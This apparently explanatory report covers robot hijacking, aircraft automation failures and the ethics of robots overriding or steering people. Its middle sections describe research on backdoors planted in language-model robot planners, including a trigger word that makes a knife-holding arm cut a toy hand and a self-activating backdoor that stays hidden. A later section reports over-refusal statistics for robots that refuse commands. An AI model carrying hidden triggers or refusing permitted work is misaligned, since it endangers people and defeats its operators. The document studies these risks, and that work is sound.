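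The Vision 60 flaws show how this can follow from another kind of intrusion, because the attacker could control the robot's satellite positioning and laser scanner as well as its movements. Researchers have also misled robots' AI models with specially designed visual patches. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) point out in *MuTRAP* that the attacker often has to tailor such a patch, or text that serves the same purpose, to a particular input and redo the work when the robot's instructions change. Their own method, a hidden change to the model itself, can work with almost any instruction.

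### Altered AI models

An altered model can do harm without making a robot move dangerously. Energize Lab's companion robots, many of them sold to families with children, are an example. In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of the company's Eiliko robot, which talks to its owner through a language model. According to TechSpot's summary, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal, the engineer from the DJI case, had gained access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet of about 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

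Azdoufal could also change what a robot said. After a reporter bought an Eiliko, he remotely altered its memory and the way its model responded. The robot then called the reporter Martha, said that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted that the Earth was flat, even when the reporter cited a teacher. Some protections held at first, such as a warning against getting into a stranger's car. But in a later test, after the reporter reconnected the robot to the internet, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

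The reporter knew about the experiment, but a child would have had no obvious sign that anyone had interfered, since the toy and its voice were the same as before. A parent who became suspicious could switch the robot off or disconnect it, though a new password might not restore its altered memory.

Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, so it is unclear whether the problem has been fixed. The Verge saw Azdoufal change the speech and memory of one robot, with its owner's agreement. He says he could have changed the whole fleet at once, which is plausible given the access he had, but he did not try it. The test also did not involve taking over the robot's movements.

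Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University in New York planted a *backdoor* in the planner of a robot with an arm and a knife. They presented the work at the IROS 2026 robotics conference. A backdoor is a hidden response that stays inactive until a particular *trigger* appears, in this case an odd word in the robot's instructions.

The attack exploits a common way of adapting language models to robots. The main model stays on a central server, and the robot's developers train a small add-on that steers the model towards a particular job, such as kitchen work. The attacker must either supply the add-on's training data or interfere with the training, but does not need access to the robot or the central model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, argues in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) that the attack is realistic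 because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use one trained by a third party.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the backdoor on seven openly available models, each with two triggers. When a trigger was present, the models produced the harmful steps in 97.3% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and trigger. Without a trigger, they avoided harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time. The researchers also ran plans for six chores, such as turning on a light, in a simulated household. For all five models they compared, the average success rate was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it.

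A buyer who tried out such a robot on ordinary chores would therefore have little reason to be suspicious. Success rates on individual chores did change a lot. In one model, the rate for "work on computer" fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while the rate for "watch TV" rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Someone with a clean copy of the planner might notice changes that large, but a customer would normally have no clean copy for comparison.

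The researchers also found that a backdoor can be set off by accident. An attacker might want many trigger words, so that no single odd word keeps turning up. When the researchers chose ten triggers using methods from earlier studies, other words set off the harmful behaviour up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method reduced this to 2.5%. A robot with a poorly made backdoor could therefore injure someone when nobody is attacking, and it would look like a malfunction to the people present.

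The physical demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on a table. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and made a cutting motion on the toy hand. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that the threat can be fatal, which is more than the demonstration showed. It established that a real robot can carry out a harmful plan produced in this way, but did not test whether the robot could injure a living person, who might pull away, or whether limiting the arm's force would prevent injury.

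Another limit is that the success rates measure written plans, not physical movements. The largest of the seven models had about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and commercial robots may use much larger models. Patel also stresses that the researchers had compromised the model in advance, so adding the trigger to an ordinary robot's instructions would not make the robot dangerous. An attacker would need some access to the robot's commands to insert the trigger, as well as access to its training. The same group has proposed a defence in which a second language model checks each step of a plan (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026, *PROTEA*).

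Another kind of backdoor works without the attacker sending a trigger. In *Silent Sabotage*, Yang (2026) hid one in the instructions of robot controllers based on language models and set it to activate after a rare sequence of the robot's own actions. The attack almost always made simulated robots stop completely or collide with something, and it was very hard to detect. The attacker does not have to be nearby or connected when it happens, so an investigator who looked only for a suspicious command just before the crash would not find one.

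### What has happened to real people

Of these cases, only the Ecovacs attacks involved hostile strangers making robots act against owners who had not consented. The Unitree, Shark, Binghamton and Energize Lab researchers showed that they could control robots they owned or had permission to use. Azdoufal's work doesn't fully fit either group, because he gained access to real users' private data. For example, he searched the Energize Lab database for the word "suicide" and retrieved conversations in which people had asked about death.

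The published accounts of these cases report racial abuse, distress and the exposure of private lives, but no physical injuries or deaths. The OECD's database lists the Ecovacs incident as harm that actually occurred and classes that harm as verbal.

They also don't show that it has never happened. Nobody seems to know how many Ecovacs vacuums the attackers reached. Hacking could also cause injuries that nobody attributes to it, because investigators who find that a robot moved unexpectedly may have no reason to look for an intruder. Swenson assumed his vacuum had a fault until someone shouted at him through it. An owner might never stop assuming a fault if the attacker was quieter or a backdoor triggered only once.

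### The risk to households

Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most British households small at present, and the record so far supports this, at least for physical injury. Robot vacuums are low to the floor and not very strong. The Vision 60 is not a consumer product, and few people have a G1 at home. The companies have reportedly fixed the DJI and Shark flaws.

The risk to privacy is harder to dismiss. The magazine advises owners to keep their apps and firmware up to date and to put smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. This is sensible, but it would have done little about the DJI or Shark flaws, which were in the companies' cloud services. A vacuum on a separate network still has to connect to the manufacturer's servers, and if those servers give a stranger the owner's access, the owner can do little except unplug it.

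People who expect the risk to grow point first to the number of robots. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) says humanoid shipments grew more than 400% in a year. It gives no source, and a large percentage can come from a small starting number, so the figure is weak evidence for how many homes will have one. The type of robot probably matters more than the number. A hijacked vacuum can frighten a dog, but a humanoid strong enough to help someone out of bed is also strong enough to hurt them. If humanoids become common, one manufacturer's mistake could expose many of them to attackers at once.

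The other argument is that attacking robots has become easier. In 2017 it took specialist knowledge of how robots are built. IOActive (2026), the firm behind the 2017 research, now argues that AI has made this knowledge unnecessary. IOActive sells security services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the DJI case independently supports it. Azdoufal reached thousands of vacuums with the help of an AI assistant, without trying to break into anyone's. But he was a software engineer, so his experience doesn't prove that anybody could do it.

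Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in a codebase without hints. But finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them, and robot makers have a poor record of this. A database launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference lists 255 publicly disclosed weaknesses specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that these were its own assessments, not proven attacks. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% for AI software.

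The two views mostly concern different periods, and both can be right. Few households today own a robot that could seriously injure them, and there is little sign that criminals are trying to make one do so. These protections have little to do with how secure the robots are. A family that buys a humanoid in a few years will lose the first protection, and will depend on the manufacturer to fix security flaws and on attackers remaining uninterested.

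## Component failures that make machines act against their operators

Swenson mistook the hijacking of his vacuum for a glitch, which was a reasonable guess. When a machine stops obeying people, it is usually because a part has failed while the motors still work at full strength. A failed part can cause an unwanted action in four main ways.

| What fails | What the machine does | Why the operator's command may not help |
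|---|---|---|
| A sensor gives a false reading that the controller treats as true | Responds to a situation that does not exist | The response continues for as long as the false reading does |
| An actuator sticks, or starts when people expect it to stay still | Keeps pressing or turning, or moves while somebody is within reach | The part cannot carry out the command, or nobody has time to give one |
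| The link to the operator drops | Carries on with its onboard program | The command never arrives |
| A software fault blocks the command | Continues what it was doing | The command arrives but has no effect |

Several failures can contribute to one accident. For example, dirt on a delivery robot's scanner could keep it from detecting a patient while its touchscreen program is frozen, leaving the nurse unable to control the robot from the screen.

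The best-documented cases of machines acting against their operators come from aircraft automation. An airliner's flight computers sense, calculate and act much as a robot does. Its recorders store sensor readings, computer commands and pilot actions, and public investigators publish the results. Few robot accidents leave comparable evidence. The comparison is limited because pilots train for emergencies, unlike most people who work near robots, and because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, as a delivery robot usually can.

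### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Its flight computers relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the computers lower the nose when the reading is too high. Three separate units supplied the reading, so a fault in one should not have affected the flight.

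The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to establish why it did. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, and marked its false angle-of-attack values as valid. The computers had a filter for bad readings, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get through it:

1. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three units for consistency.
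2. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then went back to the average. On this flight, unit 1 was producing another spike at that moment. It gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the average was about 26.
4. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall and pushed the nose down.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds this did not affect the aircraft's pitch. He regained control when the computers' figure fell below the threshold again, so pulling harder would not have helped. By then the dive had thrown almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the aircraft dived again, less severely, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

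The crew had little chance of diagnosing the fault in flight. False stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding and the pilots could not silence them, while no message before the first dive indicated a flight control problem. But they recognised that the captain's display was unreliable. He flew manually using the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive. It also helped that each computer calculated its commands twice, and that another computer took over when the two results disagreed for long enough. During the second dive, the system also switched to a mode that lacked one of the two protections that had caused the dives.

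The dives injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously, but killed nobody. The ATSB never found out what triggered the unit's fault. It considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

Flight 72 involved both the first and fourth routes. The unit supplied false data, and the program then gave its own response priority over the captain's. The computers ran the program as written, so the software fault was a design mistake. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had not detected it.

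### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and found that they were likely to affect how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. It therefore added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS also made the new model similar enough to the old one that pilots would not need simulator training. But a false reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it.

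Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the first crash. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), an engineer in Denpasar replaced a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018. The replacement was misaligned by 21 degrees, which the installation test should have revealed. The investigators could not confirm that the engineer had done the test successfully, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

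On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds the crew used two switches to cut off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. But they left out of their report their use of the switches and the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning as Flight 610.

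The captain of Flight 610 countered MCAS with the electric trim switch, which moves the stabiliser the other way. Each time he used it, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later. He did this about twenty times in a little over five minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for a checklist and then read it, and air traffic control kept giving the crew new headings. Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training.

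The captain then handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer used the trim switch too briefly and pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds (47 kg) of force, which was not enough. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The crew could reach the switches that had saved the previous flight. To use them, the pilots had to recognise the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", and nothing in the cockpit linked what was happening to that procedure. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the crew to correct each one. They never simulated a false sensor reading triggering MCAS, or MCAS moving the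 stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees it could command at low speed.

Boeing also classified unwanted activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to trace systematically how individual failures could combine. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have exposed the weakness.

The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, came less than five months later, on 10 March 2019. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), describes how the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one reached no more than 15.3. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. This crew did cut off the electric trim, so a third automatic command had no effect. But the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down, and they could not turn the stabiliser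 by hand against the force of the air. They restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew pulled with up to 110 pounds of force but could not stop the dive, and all 157 people on board died.

Investigators still disagree about how much of this the machine caused. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the Ethiopian bureau gave a single probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the report to also include the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and noted that Boeing had informed airlines about MCAS four months before this crash.

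The NTSB has a point about Flight 302, since its crew could have known more than the Lion Air pilots did. But the crew used the switches and still crashed. A designer who relies on people to correct a malfunction has to allow for the fact that even the correct procedure can come too late.

Boeing has since changed MCAS. It now needs both sensors to agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

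### A drone, a factory robot and a humanoid

On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, during a test flight. Under its lost-link procedure, it should have followed a programmed route back to the airfield, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained contact through another control station about half an hour later and brought it back. The New York Times reported that month that the Navy blamed a software problem.

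Nobody was hurt, but the operators had no direct control over the aircraft for that half-hour. Once it left its programmed route, it was operating itself in a way that no one had intended.

Factory robots more often injure people through unexpected starts. In June 2016 an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, entered a robot's enclosure with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration found that the company had not used the procedures that keep a machine's power off while people work on it.

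In Elsea's case the arm was probably not broken. A robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one without power, and clearing the fault may let it start. No command from outside the enclosure would have stopped it in time. The way to prevent this kind of accident is to disconnect the power before anyone goes in.

In July 2025, a malfunctioning Unitree H1 humanoid robot nearly injured its handlers. The robot, which belonged to REK, a company that stages robot fights, was hanging from a support when it began kicking and thrashing violently. REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, said the team had started a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. That would explain the thrashing, because a balance controller designed for a robot standing on the floor may keep making larger corrections when its feet touch nothing. This is one company's account of a short video, and no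 public investigator has checked it.

The H1 incident resembles what roboticists call the "reality gap", in which a model trained in simulation meets physical conditions that the simulation left out. Perlo and colleagues list this among the causes of accidental harm, along with badly specified goals and failing hardware. They also cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after AI-controlled robots arrived. These reports are concerning, but faster work or more machines could explain the rise as well as malfunctions could.

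### Can designers prevent every accident?

After each of the aircraft accidents, engineers fixed the flaw that investigators had found. Some researchers argue that there will always be another flaw. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies the argument to weapons.

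The argument is that serious accidents will occasionally happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even if everyone involved is competent and careful. A system is *complex* if its parts can interact in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see, so nobody can list all the dangerous combinations in advance. It is *tightly coupled* if there is no slack between its parts, so a failure in one immediately affects the next and people may not have time to intervene.

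UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once launched, to have both properties. Many would depend on machine learning, and in 2016 nobody could formally prove how such systems would behave. An enemy would try to jam or deceive them. A commander might also choose radio silence to preserve surprise, losing the ability to notice a malfunction and stop the weapon. Weapons on opposing sides could trigger each other, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets.

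On this view, adding a human supervisor or backup parts does not solve the problem, because each addition creates new interactions. Citing earlier research, UNIDIR says automation is most likely to surprise its operators when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. The Lion Air captain faced all three conditions with MCAS.

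The opposing view, *high reliability theory*, is based on organisations that do dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. Its examples include air traffic control, nuclear power stations and the crews of aircraft carriers. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, let people on the spot respond to surprises and learn from mistakes. The theory's supporters conclude that good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe.

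The European certification rules for the A330 set stricter limits on failures with worse effects. A hazardous failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few of the people on board, could occur at most once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion. The Qantas design flaw is known to have caused a dive on one flight in more than 28 million hours, which is within the limit for a hazardous failure. The ATSB counted only three occurrences of the underlying sensor-unit fault in over 128 million hours of operation.

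The two theories conflict less than they appear to. Perrow argues that accidents cannot be eliminated, while the reply is that they can become very rare. A rate of one in 28 million hours is consistent with both. The important disagreement is about whether a particular accident was unavoidable. Flight 72 is a good example for Perrow, because an unexplained fault combined with an unnoticed flaw in the filter and the result took less than two seconds.

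The 737 MAX crashes are a much weaker example of a "normal" accident in Perrow's sense. Boeing could have simulated a false sensor reading, required two sensors to agree and told pilots that MCAS existed. The Indonesian investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said that nine things had contributed to the Lion Air crash, and that it might not have happened if any one of them had been absent (reported by Malaysiakini). This resembles Perrow's chain of interactions, but it also means there were nine opportunities to prevent the crash. Calling such an accident "normal" risks excusing people who missed an ordinary precaution.

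UNIDIR answers the reliability theorists better by arguing that organisations often fail to learn. It cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of the two theories, which includes faulty reporting among the obstacles to learning. The incomplete report from the previous Lion Air flight is a good example. The captain did send a report to the airline's safety department, but it arrived outside office hours and nobody processed it before the crash.

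Weapons and household robots are also unlikely to match aviation's record soon. Aviation built that record over many millions of flight hours, with onboard recorders and investigators who publish their findings. No investigator visits the home when a household robot knocks somebody over. Armed forces keep many failures secret, and their weapons may see little realistic use before a war.

One advantage of robots is that designers can often loosen the coupling. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace and can stop safely gives people seconds to react that the Qantas captain did not have. This is much harder to achieve with a missile, or with a humanoid that will fall over if it loses power.

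### What difference does an attacker make?

None of these accidents involved an attacker. That doesn't change the victims' injuries, but it does change what they can complain about. Someone hurt by a hijacked robot can complain of the attacker's intent, or at least indifference, whereas a stuck actuator is capable of neither.

The victim of a malfunction may still have been wronged. The passengers on Flight 610 were owed a properly tested sensor and pilots who knew what was installed in their aircraft. The passengers on Flight 72 have a weaker complaint, because Airbus had reviewed and tested the software extensively and the fault was almost unheard of. People may reasonably feel more anger at an attacker than at a careless manufacturer, but that is a poor reason to protect them less from carelessness, since they have the same interest in not being injured in both cases.

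The cause matters little to the operator in the first few seconds. A nurse who sees the delivery robot heading for a patient should move the patient and stop the robot if that is safe, without waiting to find out whether it has been hacked. The cause matters more afterwards. The faulty Qantas unit worked normally once someone had switched it off and on again, but restarting a hacked robot may leave the intruder's access intact. A restart can also hide a fault that will return, so the nurse should report the incident even if the robot now works normally.

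Operators should also be judged by what they could have known and done. The Lion Air pilots cannot fairly be blamed for failing to identify MCAS, a function nobody had told them about. The crew before them had never heard of it either, but it is fairer to ask why that crew left the most important facts out of their report.

The absence of an attacker matters most for the designer. When a criminal hijacks a robot, the designer may have left it vulnerable, but someone else chose to do the harm. In a malfunction nobody made that choice, so the designer's own decisions are more directly connected to the injury. Whether this should also change legal liability is a separate question.

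A designer can sometimes defend a malfunction as extremely unlikely, but only if the fault occurs by chance. No system is free of faults, and it can be reasonable to accept one that will almost never matter. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart caused a dive on one known flight in 28 million flight hours, but an attacker who could feed false readings to the flight computers could deliberately reproduce that spacing as often as they liked.

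## How robots overrule people and steer their decisions

A machine *overrides* a person when its action prevails over what the person commanded or was trying to do. The Qantas aircraft did this when it kept diving for nearly two seconds while the captain pulled back on his sidestick. A robot can also *steer* people, changing their decisions through instruction, persuasion, pressure or false information without opposing them. If the delivery robot tells a visitor that the nearest exit is closed, she turns round and walks the other way of her own accord.

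Hijackers and malfunctions can cause both, but so can robots that work properly, and some overrides save lives.

### What people lose

A machine can override people by force, as the 737 MAX's MCAS software did when it repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down against the pilots' inputs. In a lockout, the machine stops accepting commands from an authorized person, as when an intruder disconnects the operator of a Vision 60 robot dog. A machine can also act too fast for anyone to respond, as did the industrial robot that killed factory worker Regina Elsea.

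| Form | What the delivery robot might do | Main interest harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical override | Park across a doorway while somebody tries to get through | Freedom of action, and safety if the force is large |
| Lockout | Ignore the nurse and the dispatcher | Freedom of action, and safety if the robot is moving |
| Acting before anyone can respond | Swing out of a lift into a patient | Safety |
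| Steering | Send a visitor the wrong way | Informed choice |

A robot can harm one of these interests without harming the others. If it gently blocks a ward door, it may injure nobody, but it still stops a visitor from going where she is entitled to go. If it gives her false directions, she can still walk wherever she likes and may be safe, but she is deciding where to go based on false information from an intruder or a fault.

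Some steering is harmless or even helpful. If a robot accurately warns a visitor that the floor is wet, she can make a better decision than she could have alone. Pressure influences her without giving her a reason of this kind. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) studied small talk with a robot that ran on a language model, and some participants felt an "obligation" to respond to it. The robot could also mislead people without anyone intending it to. One participant asked whether they had seen the robot while walking past an archway one building away, and it replied that they probably had.

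A robot's body can also steer people. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot might hand somebody an object but be physically unable to take it back, so the person has to keep it. They call this a kind of "dark pattern", a design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make. A robot might also close its eyes, as if it had stopped watching, while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording.

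### When override is legitimate

Automatic emergency braking shows that a machine should sometimes prevail over a person. The car detects an obstacle, usually warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not react in time. The driver has not commanded this, but doesn't want to crash and would almost certainly have braked with another second to think. The intervention is also brief and ends by itself. Such a system can still do harm, for example by braking hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind, so its error rate should be low.

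A care robot that blocks a confused patient is a harder case. Suppose a patient with dementia heads for a stairwell at night, and the robot parks in front of the door. Unlike the driver, she wants to do what the robot prevents. Blocking her is defensible only because she can't understand the danger. It would be wrong to block a patient who understood the risks and wanted to leave the hospital against medical advice, but even doctors find it difficult to tell these two patients apart.

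Other people's safety can also justify an override. Hardly anyone would say that a robot wrongs a murderer by blocking his way. In McClurg (2025), *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, 150 men from a university played a school shooter. When a simulated robot raced in front of them with a siren, lights and smoke, they hit 46.6% fewer victims than a group that faced no robot. Role-play in a headset is a poor guide to what a real attacker would do, so this is weak evidence for putting such robots in schools.

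People also seem to approve of robots that refuse dangerous orders. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a survey in which participants read short scenarios and rated the robot's trustworthiness out of 7. A robot that carried out an unsafe command scored 2.84. One that refused out of concern for people scored 6.11, and one that proposed a safer alternative scored 6.20. The commands were unsafe by design, so we can't infer much from these ratings about how people would react to a robot that refused by mistake.

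In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who write about the ethics of robot care, warn of a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". If a robot is allowed to stop an old woman from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, it might next stop her from using the stove, going out in the rain or pouring a second glass of wine. Each restriction would make her a little safer, but together they could leave her living under a machine's supervision in her own home.

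A slippery slope towards robots overruling people more often is plausible because care companies get blamed when a customer breaks a hip, but seldom when a customer is bored. *When Robots Say No* uses computer simulations to show how the trade-off between safety and obedience could look in practice. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule of refusing risky commands reduced this to 25.8%, with about 11 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A policy that the robot learned by trial and error reduced the unsafe rate to 0.5%, but with about 19 refusals per episode, of which only 78% were justified. A company worried about injuries might well choose the learned policy, even though its customers would face more unnecessary refusals.

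The best answer to the Sharkeys is to say in advance where the slope stops. Medical ethics has long had to do this for human carers. Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* asks, roughly, whether the patient faces a serious and preventable harm, whether the intervention will probably prevent it, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether something less restrictive would work. Adapted to robots, and combined with the requirements for designed autonomy, these tests suggest five conditions:

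1. Serious harm to the person or to somebody else is likely and close.
2. The person cannot make the decision, has no time to make it, or is about to harm others.
3. Milder measures, such as a spoken warning or a call to a nurse, would not be enough, and the robot uses no more force or time than it needs.
4. Somebody with the responsibility to do so has approved this kind of intervention beforehand.
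5. The intervention ends by itself or somebody responsible can end it, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

The case of the woman on the chair probably fails the second condition, since she may already know that she could fall. Emergency braking and the robot at the stairwell can meet all five conditions.

A hijacked robot always fails the fourth condition and often the fifth. If an intruder makes the robot block the stairwell as a prank, and this happens to save the patient from a fall, the good outcome is luck, and the nurse has no reason to expect it again.

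A faulty robot usually fails the first condition. People had approved the Qantas computers' protection against stalls, but the aircraft was not stalling. Similarly, a care robot that mistook the toilet door for the door to the stairs could keep a patient from using the toilet. A nurse who made the same honest mistake might deserve forgiveness, but her override would still not be legitimate. She would also stop once somebody pointed out the mistake, which a robot with a failed sensor may not do.

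### Following a robot that is wrong

Legitimate and illegitimate overrides can look the same to a patient or visitor, and steering works only if people go along with it. It therefore matters how often people show *overtrust*, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants. *Automation bias* is a closely related tendency to defer to an automated system when other information contradicts it. Someone with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine did not report one. Early research on automation bias concerned autopilots and factories.

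*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the experiment was about. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

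While the participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in, which was in the other direction.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 participants took part in smaller trials of different kinds of failure. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must therefore have been in the smaller trials. In one of these trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way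 out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The main experiment's result is striking, but it was not absurd for people to follow the robot. The robot was pointing to an exit in an unfamiliar building, under a sign that identified it as a guide. The dark-room test is better evidence of overtrust, but it included very few people.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several other explanations the researchers proposed. Participants may have guessed that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that following it was part of the experiment. Some did not follow the robot, but only when it made a mistake during the emergency itself. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, by contrast, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. The Georgia Tech team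 suspects that time pressure led participants to see the robot as an authority figure. This may be right, but urgency was not the only difference between the physical experiment and the simulations.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem and colleagues (2015) tested a faulty robot in a home setting, without an emergency. The robot made strange requests of 40 participants. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) cite two of these in *Piggybacking Robots*, throwing away private letters and pouring orange juice into a flower pot. Participants who had already seen the robot behave erratically rated it as less reliable on a questionnaire, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked. Participants were more reluctant to comply when the result could not be undone.

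### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory. They placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves doing that. The experiment involved 108 people in 72 trials, and none of them met a researcher until afterwards.

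| What the robot asked for | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To be let in, disguised as a cookie delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise was a clear box of cookies labelled with the name of an invented company. It raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%, and almost everyone who saw it said afterwards that they thought the robot was delivering cookies. Without it, people said the situation was "weird" and that they couldn't tell what the robot was trying to do. One group asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, and let it in after it repeated its request.

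The most quoted result is that people helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which they mentioned the possibility of a bomb. The interview may have made them seem more reckless than they were. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who had refused why they hadn't let the robot in. The first question could have led people to think of the worst thing the robot might have been carrying, so those who mentioned a bomb may not have thought of one while holding the door. The difference in how often people helped, compared with those who didn't mention a bomb, was also not statistically significant.

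Booth and colleagues say individuals were "as likely" to let the robot in as out, because the difference between 19% and 40% was not significant. But with only 26 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The effects of the disguise and of being in a group are much better supported. They are also more worrying for security, because an attacker can easily copy the disguise with a box of cookies, and people in a group may each assume that somebody else would object if there were a problem.

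### Obedience and resistance

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would keep obeying a robot when they wanted to stop. UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014) describes the tasks, which included singing at different pitches, clicking repeatedly on an icon and spending 80 minutes changing the endings of hundreds of file names from "jpg" to "png". Some participants took orders from a 27-year-old man, and others from "Jim", a small humanoid Nao robot that sat on the desk and spoke in a neutral voice.

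IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports on a small study in which 12 of 14 people (86%) obeyed a man and 6 of 13 (46%) obeyed a small plastic robot. The study shows that a robot can pressure people, since those who obeyed it kept renaming files, often after arguing with it. But despite the headline, fewer than half obeyed the robot, and it was much less effective than the man. Some participants assumed that it was malfunctioning because its orders were so odd.

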